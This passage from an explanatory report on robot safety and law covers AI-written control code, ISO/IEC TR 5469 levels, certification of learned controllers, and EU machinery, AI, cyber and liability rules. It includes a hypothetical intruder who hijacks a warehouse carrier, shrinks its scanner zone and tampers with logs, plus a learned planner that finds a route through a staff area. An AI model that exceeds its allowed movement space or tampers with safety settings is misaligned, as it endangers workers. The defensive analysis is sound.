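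These experiments were small, were run by a company with an interest in the result, and measured speed and success but not safety. The model also did not write the low-level software that moves the legs. But the experiments show that an AI model can connect to an unfamiliar robot and get it moving in minutes, so a shortage of skilled programmers will no longer limit how much untested control code reaches real machines.

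The amount of code also affects the evidence for safety, because reviewers can't vouch for code they don't have time to understand. With Claude's help, the 2025 team wrote 10,309 lines, about nine times as many as the other team. Participants on both teams suspected that the team without Claude understood the software library better. The newer model needed only 1,045 lines, which makes review much more practical.

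Passing a test isn't enough to show that a machine is safe. In 2025, a team using Claude trained software to recognise a green ball. The software worked in testing but failed at first when the ball lay on green artificial grass. A safety case would have listed the background colour as a condition of use only if somebody had thought of it.

When an engineer uses AI to write code, the maker can treat the result as an update, with a review, shadow mode and a staged release. Code that a robot writes in the middle of a job has no track record, and it may never run again, so field data won't build up for it. The evidence that it is safe has to come from the limits and checks around it. The robot can restrict the code to a short list of tested movements, such as "walk to this point", with speed and force limits that the code can't change. It can also run the code in simulation first, though a simulation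 that the same AI sets up may repeat its mistakes.

### Sorting AI by its job

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by its role in a machine's safety functions. The examples here apply the report's levels to a warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A neural network decides whether a person is in the way and stops the robot |
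| A2 | Part of a safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the brakes |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A language model helps to write or test the stop function |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner drives too close to people, so the protective stop has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | A model sorts the warehouse's customer emails |

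The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II unless engineers add other methods. Nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods for class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line could be in class I, while a thoroughly tested, frozen neural network might be in class II. A network that keeps learning without limits is a likely candidate for class III.

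This scheme is more useful than asking whether a robot "contains AI", because the same network can be harmless at level D and unacceptable at A1. A designer can also move the network to a less demanding level by adding an independent scanner that makes the stopping decision. The boundary between C and D needs the most care, because a planner that keeps triggering the protective stop belongs in C even if the planner and the stop share no parts.

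TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so a maker can't certify a robot to it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, turns the guidance into requirements and has other parts for guidance and worked examples.

### Can a learned controller be certified?

Many safety engineers believe nobody can certify a learned controller for a function whose failure could kill someone. They can't write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so they can't check the controller against one. They can't calculate its failure rate from component data, and testing each version directly would take tens of millions of hours. An attacker can also search for the rare inputs that make the controller fail.

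Others answer that the controller doesn't need such a certificate if other safeguards surround it and the fleet supplies data. Suppose a robot meets a person in its path once an hour and is allowed to hit someone at most once in 10 million hours. If an independent lidar stop misses one person in 10,000, the learned detector can miss one in 1,000 and the robot will still meet that limit. Engineers can verify these rates in a few weeks, with about 3,000 varied test encounters for the detector and about 30,000 for the lidar, whereas testing the combined rate directly would be impractical.

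The calculation fails if both protections share a weakness. If fog blinds the lidar and the camera together in one encounter in a million, the robot hits someone about 11 times as often as the target allows. Engineers would again need millions of encounters to show that this doesn't happen. The architecture therefore removes most of the need for evidence about the network, but engineers must still show that the two protections fail independently.

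The second view is convincing for a slow warehouse carrier, because a simple scanner can detect anything in the way and stopping is nearly always safe. It is weaker for a car in traffic, because braking for every object near the road would make driving impossible. The learned software has to determine which objects matter, so it is at level A1 whether or not the maker describes it that way.

Much of the evidence for safety then has to come from field data, but even Waymo's record is too short to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours. That would take 30 million hours, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million at an assumed average of 15 mph. Its 3 serious crashes work out to one every 6 million hours, but this isn't a failure rate for the software because it counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo doesn't treat the record as proof that a new version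 is safe enough. It makes that decision before release, using its safety case, and later checks it against the crash data.

A company with 50 humanoids running day and night would need 68 years to collect 30 million hours, so it can't rely on field data for a high-risk function. Until its fleet is much larger, it has to keep people out of reach, limit the robot's force, or use something simpler than a neural network to decide when to stop.

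## What law and standards require, and who answers for harm

To sell an autonomous machine in the European Union, a maker must meet legal requirements, sign a declaration that it has met them and, for some learned components, have an outside body examine the design. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It describes what a machine must do but leaves most figures, such as permitted failure rates, to technical standards.

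Following a standard is voluntary but can have a legal effect. If the EU has listed a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker of a factory arm gets this presumption from ISO 10218:2025 only once the EU has listed the standard's European version. Makers of two-legged robots don't yet have an equivalent standard to follow, because ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. UL 4600 can help a company organise its safety evidence, but as an American standard it creates no presumption in Europe.

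The regulation excludes road vehicles, aircraft, machines specially designed for the police or the military, and many household appliances. It covers the wheeled carriers that move shelves around a warehouse.

### One warehouse carrier

Suppose a carrier travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. A learned planner chooses its routes, a laser scanner stops it when someone is in the way, and a supervisor in an office monitors it over the building's Wi-Fi.

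Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III requires "protection against corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software, data or connections. Connecting another device, such as a technician's laptop or a remote server, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on, such as the size of the area the scanner watches, and protect them adequately. The carrier must be able to show which safety software it is running. It must also collect evidence whenever someone changes its software or settings, with or without permission. If an intruder shrank the scanner's area, there would be evidence of the change unless the intruder could also erase it.

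Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", as far as is appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The regulation doesn't list such attempts. A carrier that obeys anyone on the Wi-Fi would probably fail this requirement, because researchers have published so many flaws of this kind that its maker could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a maker must foresee an intruder who bribes a supplier to alter a chip.

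Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". If the carrier's planner learns that the shortest route crosses the area where staff eat lunch, a separate monitor should keep the carrier out, because the planner is the part that found the shortcut. The regulation also forbids the machine and its operators from changing safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The carrier may therefore learn to brake more smoothly, as long as it still brakes in time.

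A hijacked carrier can run over somebody's foot even within its permitted aisle, so the regulation requires a protected enclosure, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it.

### What the remote supervisor may do

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function and must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor receives information and alerts but can only command the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out one of these commands.

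An intruder at the supervisor's computer could therefore restart a compliant carrier but couldn't make it ignore a person in front of the scanner. The three-command limit applies only to the supervisory function, so the connection that sends the carrier its ordinary jobs needs separate protection.

One part of this rule is badly worded. It allows the supervisor to start, move or stop the carrier only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, the rule forbids a supervisor whose video fails from stopping the carrier, just when a stop may be most urgent. The condition makes sense only for starting and moving. Until the EU clarifies it, a sensible design would make the carrier stop by itself when the supervisor loses the view.

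### Who checks the design

Makers may assess most machinery themselves. For certain categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has put forward to assess products. It can examine a sample of the product, the maker's whole quality system or each machine.

| Part of the carrier | Who assesses it under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Planner with no safety function | The carrier's maker |
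| Laser scanner that detects people | The scanner's maker, if it follows a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Network that keeps learning and decides when to stop | A notified body |
| The same network, frozen before delivery | Open to argument |

The last row is uncertain because the regulation's definitions do not cover self-evolving behaviour. The phrase most naturally describes a system that changes while in use, but a broader reading would include any behaviour that came from machine learning. On the narrow reading, a maker can avoid outside assessment by freezing the network, even though a frozen detector can still miss a crouching worker. The broader reading would protect people better but would send many more products to a limited number of notified bodies.

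Someone who changes a machine can become its legal manufacturer. Suppose the warehouse installs another company's software that raises the carrier's top speed to 3 metres per second. If the carrier brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its braking distance grows from 0.56 to 2.25 metres, so it needs a new scanner and changes to its safety controls. The change is a "substantial modification", and the warehouse must assess the carrier and declare that it complies.

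An update that the maker planned from the start does not count as a substantial modification. The maker's original risk assessment must cover the foreseeable hazards of the ways the machine is intended to change. Much of the difficult work therefore falls to the maker, who has to judge in 2027, for example, how a network retrained in 2029 might behave.

### Why the AI Act no longer applies directly

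The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. A learned stopping function in a carrier could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to those in Section B.

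The European Commission must now write comparable safeguards into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as its rules on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

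Industry argues that a maker shouldn't have to satisfy two laws for one component. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, which represents the mobility sector, welcomes the wider reform as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation.

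The amending regulation only partly supports this argument. According to one recital, the two laws might overlap in machinery. According to another, the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and makers can already combine the paperwork. The change therefore probably saves makers administrative work more than it removes conflicting safety requirements.

Trade unions object that the change leaves a gap in workers' protection. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, but the AI safeguards may arrive as late as August 2028, more than 18 months later. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products by a year, to the same date in 2028. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions with self-evolving behaviour, but this requirement less clearly covers those that use a frozen network, which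 no longer learns after training.

The unions have a stronger argument about employers' duty to inform workers. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery, and it is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. National labour law may fill the gap, but protection will then vary by country. AI that monitors workers' performance is in a separate high-risk category and stays directly under the Act.

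### Security updates and early warnings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for connected products. Its main duties, including secure design, apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected time in use if that is shorter, according to Springlex's reproduction of the law (2024).

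Five years of security support is short for industrial equipment that may run for 10 to 15. The law requires makers to consider several factors in setting the support period, so five years should not become the default. If a maker supported a carrier for only five years and it worked for 12, the warehouse would have no promise of security repairs for the last seven.

The duty to report attacks began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting system run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

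| Report | Attackers are exploiting a flaw | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national response team and ENISA. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that the maker must also tell affected users. This gives a warehouse a chance to disconnect its carriers before an intruder reaches them. The reporting duty already covers products sold before the main duties begin. Failure to report can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour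 Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw triggers a report only if reliable evidence shows that somebody has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The evidence that Universal Robots and CISA described in May 2026 would therefore not have required a report of the PolyScope flaw in factory arms. This rule limits the number of reports about theoretical flaws, but it may also delay the first reports until after attacks have begun.

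The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a maker's duty to report continues after support for a product ends, but its duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. A maker may therefore have to report that intruders are hijacking its old robots even though the Act no longer requires it to fix them.

### Europe, the United States and Japan

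The three jurisdictions differ mainly in how much they check before a machine goes into service.

| | European Union | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | An authority approves the vehicle type before sale | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | The vehicle must meet national safety standards |
| Driverless taxi service | National authorities decide where it may run | States set most of the conditions | The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission |
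| Humanoid in a factory | The maker must meet the Machinery Regulation before sale | The employer must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards | The employer must generally fence off industrial robots or show that contact isn't dangerous |

American regulators rely heavily on correcting problems after they appear. This lets companies introduce new designs quickly, and federal crash reports have made it possible to study Waymo's record in detail. But it also exposes the public to flaws before anyone has found them, such as the one that let a Waymo drive onto a flooded road. European approval before sale can catch some of these flaws, though it can't cover every situation or later update.

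Japan's rules for driverless services, in force since April 2023, require the operator to have someone supervise the vehicles, remotely or on board. The same reform lets small, remotely operated delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 kilometres per hour (about 1.7 metres per second) after the operator notifies the authorities. Simple protections work well at such low speeds.

Humanoids come mainly under general rules for machines, workplaces and consumer products in all three places. Relying on these rules is manageable in a factory, where an employer controls who comes near the robots, but less so in a home.

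### Two kinds of law

Liability under computer-crime law depends on whether someone had permission, so an intruder who enters the carrier's control system can commit an offence even if the carrier never moves. Under injury law, it depends on what happened to the victim, who caused it and whether they acted carelessly or intentionally. A warehouse employee who uses a valid login to drive the carrier at a colleague may have a defence to a charge of unauthorised access, but not to a charge of assault.

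Some computer-crime laws also cover physical injury. In the United States, a person who intentionally damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury can face up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. But a prison sentence doesn't compensate the victim, and the police may never identify the intruder, so victims often depend on a claim against a company.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes such claims easier for products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

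The directive treats software as a product. It also counts a digital service as a component if the machine can't perform one of its functions without it, such as a cloud service that a carrier depends on for its maps. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and any security requirements that affect safety.

Under the directive, makers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. They can't use this defence for faulty software, or for a missing update that the machine needed to remain safe, if the software or update was within their control. A maker that can supply updates has such control, so its responsibility continues after the sale.

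### A hijacked carrier injures a visitor

Suppose a warehouse buys the carrier in March 2028. In October, researchers publicly report a flaw in a supplier's radio software. In December, before anyone has installed a fix, an intruder uses the flaw to take control, shrinks the area the scanner monitors and drives the carrier into a visitor, breaking her leg.

The visitor's most promising claim is against the *maker*. If she shows that an outsider could change the scanner's settings because the carrier didn't meet the Machinery Regulation's security requirements, the court must presume that the carrier was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Under the directive, a third party's act or omission, here the intruder's crime, doesn't reduce the maker's liability to her when a defect also contributed to the damage. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer.

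The *supplier* is also liable if its radio software made the carrier defective. It can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the carrier's design, for instance because the maker ignored an instruction to keep the radio away from the motors. If both companies are liable and a court awards, say, €90,000, the visitor can collect the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Free software that volunteers develop outside any business is exempt, but a maker that builds such software into its carrier remains responsible for the carrier.

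The warehouse is not automatically liable under the directive, because it only operates the carrier. The visitor would have to use national law, under which liability usually depends on whether the warehouse took reasonable care. A court might consider whether the warehouse knew about the flaw, kept the carriers on a separate network and let visitors walk where the carriers worked.

The *intruder* is the most to blame of the four. They are liable for the injury and have probably committed several crimes, but they are also the least likely to pay damages.

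The reason the carrier was unpatched affects the result.

| Why there was no repair | Maker | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The maker had not issued one | Weakest position | Liable only if it was careless in some other way |
| The warehouse had postponed it | Probably still liable if the carrier was defective, but may recover some of the cost from the warehouse | Probably careless, unless it had a good safety reason to wait |
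| Support had ended, in a case years later | Uncertain | Harder to excuse if it kept the carrier near visitors |

A warehouse that postpones an update in order to test it should disconnect the carriers or keep visitors away in the meantime.

The last row will probably lead to disputes. A maker's duty to repair flaws may end after five years under the Cyber Resilience Act, but claims for a defective product can generally arise for ten. If the maker could still send an update in year seven, the visitor can argue that it still had control. The maker can answer that nobody is entitled to expect free security repairs two years after the product's support period ended. The directive doesn't clearly settle this, so the courts will have to decide.

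The outcome could differ elsewhere. In American state courts, a maker can argue that the intruder's crime, not the defect, was the legal cause of the injury. This argument is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, so a public warning about the flaw helps the victim. Japan's product liability law covers manufactured goods but not software on its own, so the visitor could claim more easily against the carrier's maker than against the radio software's supplier.

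### What the machine has to record

All of these claims depend on finding out what happened. The carrier hit the visitor while its scanner reported a clear aisle. Dirt on the lens, a technician's mistake, a false laser signal or an intruder could have caused this, and without records investigators may not be able to tell which.

| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Every change to a safety setting, with the time and account | A dirty scanner from one whose area somebody has shrunk |
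| The source of each movement command | A planner's mistake from an outsider's command |
| Raw scanner and camera data from just before the impact | A detector that missed a person from a sensor that received false signals |
| A fingerprint of the installed software | A fault in the official version from an altered program |

Raw data takes the most space, but the carrier needs to keep only the data from around an event. At an assumed 20 megabytes per second, the last minute before an emergency stop takes 1.2 gigabytes. The carrier can continuously overwrite old data and save the most recent data when it stops hard or touches something. Even raw data may not settle every case, because a false laser echo can look real. The camera images may reveal the difference.

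European Union machinery law requires makers to enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, makers must also enable recording of the safety decisions made by software-based protections and keep that data for one year. Both records serve only to show authorities, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured visitor no right to see them.

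She can ask a court to order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive once she shows that her claim is plausible. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that the carrier was defective. But she has three years to bring a claim, and the maker may delete the decision data after one year. If she sues after 18 months, the maker can reply that it lawfully deleted the data. A better rule would require makers to keep all records of a collision until the deadline for claims has passed. Keeping all recordings that long would be excessive, since the cameras also film workers doing their jobs.

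The records also have to survive the attack. An intruder with full rights on the carrier's main computer can delete logs stored on it or add false entries that blame a technician. A separate recorder that accepts new entries but never changes old ones makes this much harder. The carrier can also send a fingerprint of the log to an outside server every few seconds, so that investigators can detect later changes. If the intruder cuts the connection, investigators can tell from the missing fingerprints when the record stopped being reliable.

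The maker needs usable records within hours of the collision. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident. The warning must state whether the maker suspects unlawful or malicious acts. If the police have taken the carrier away with the only copy of the log inside, the maker may have to send that warning without having seen the log.
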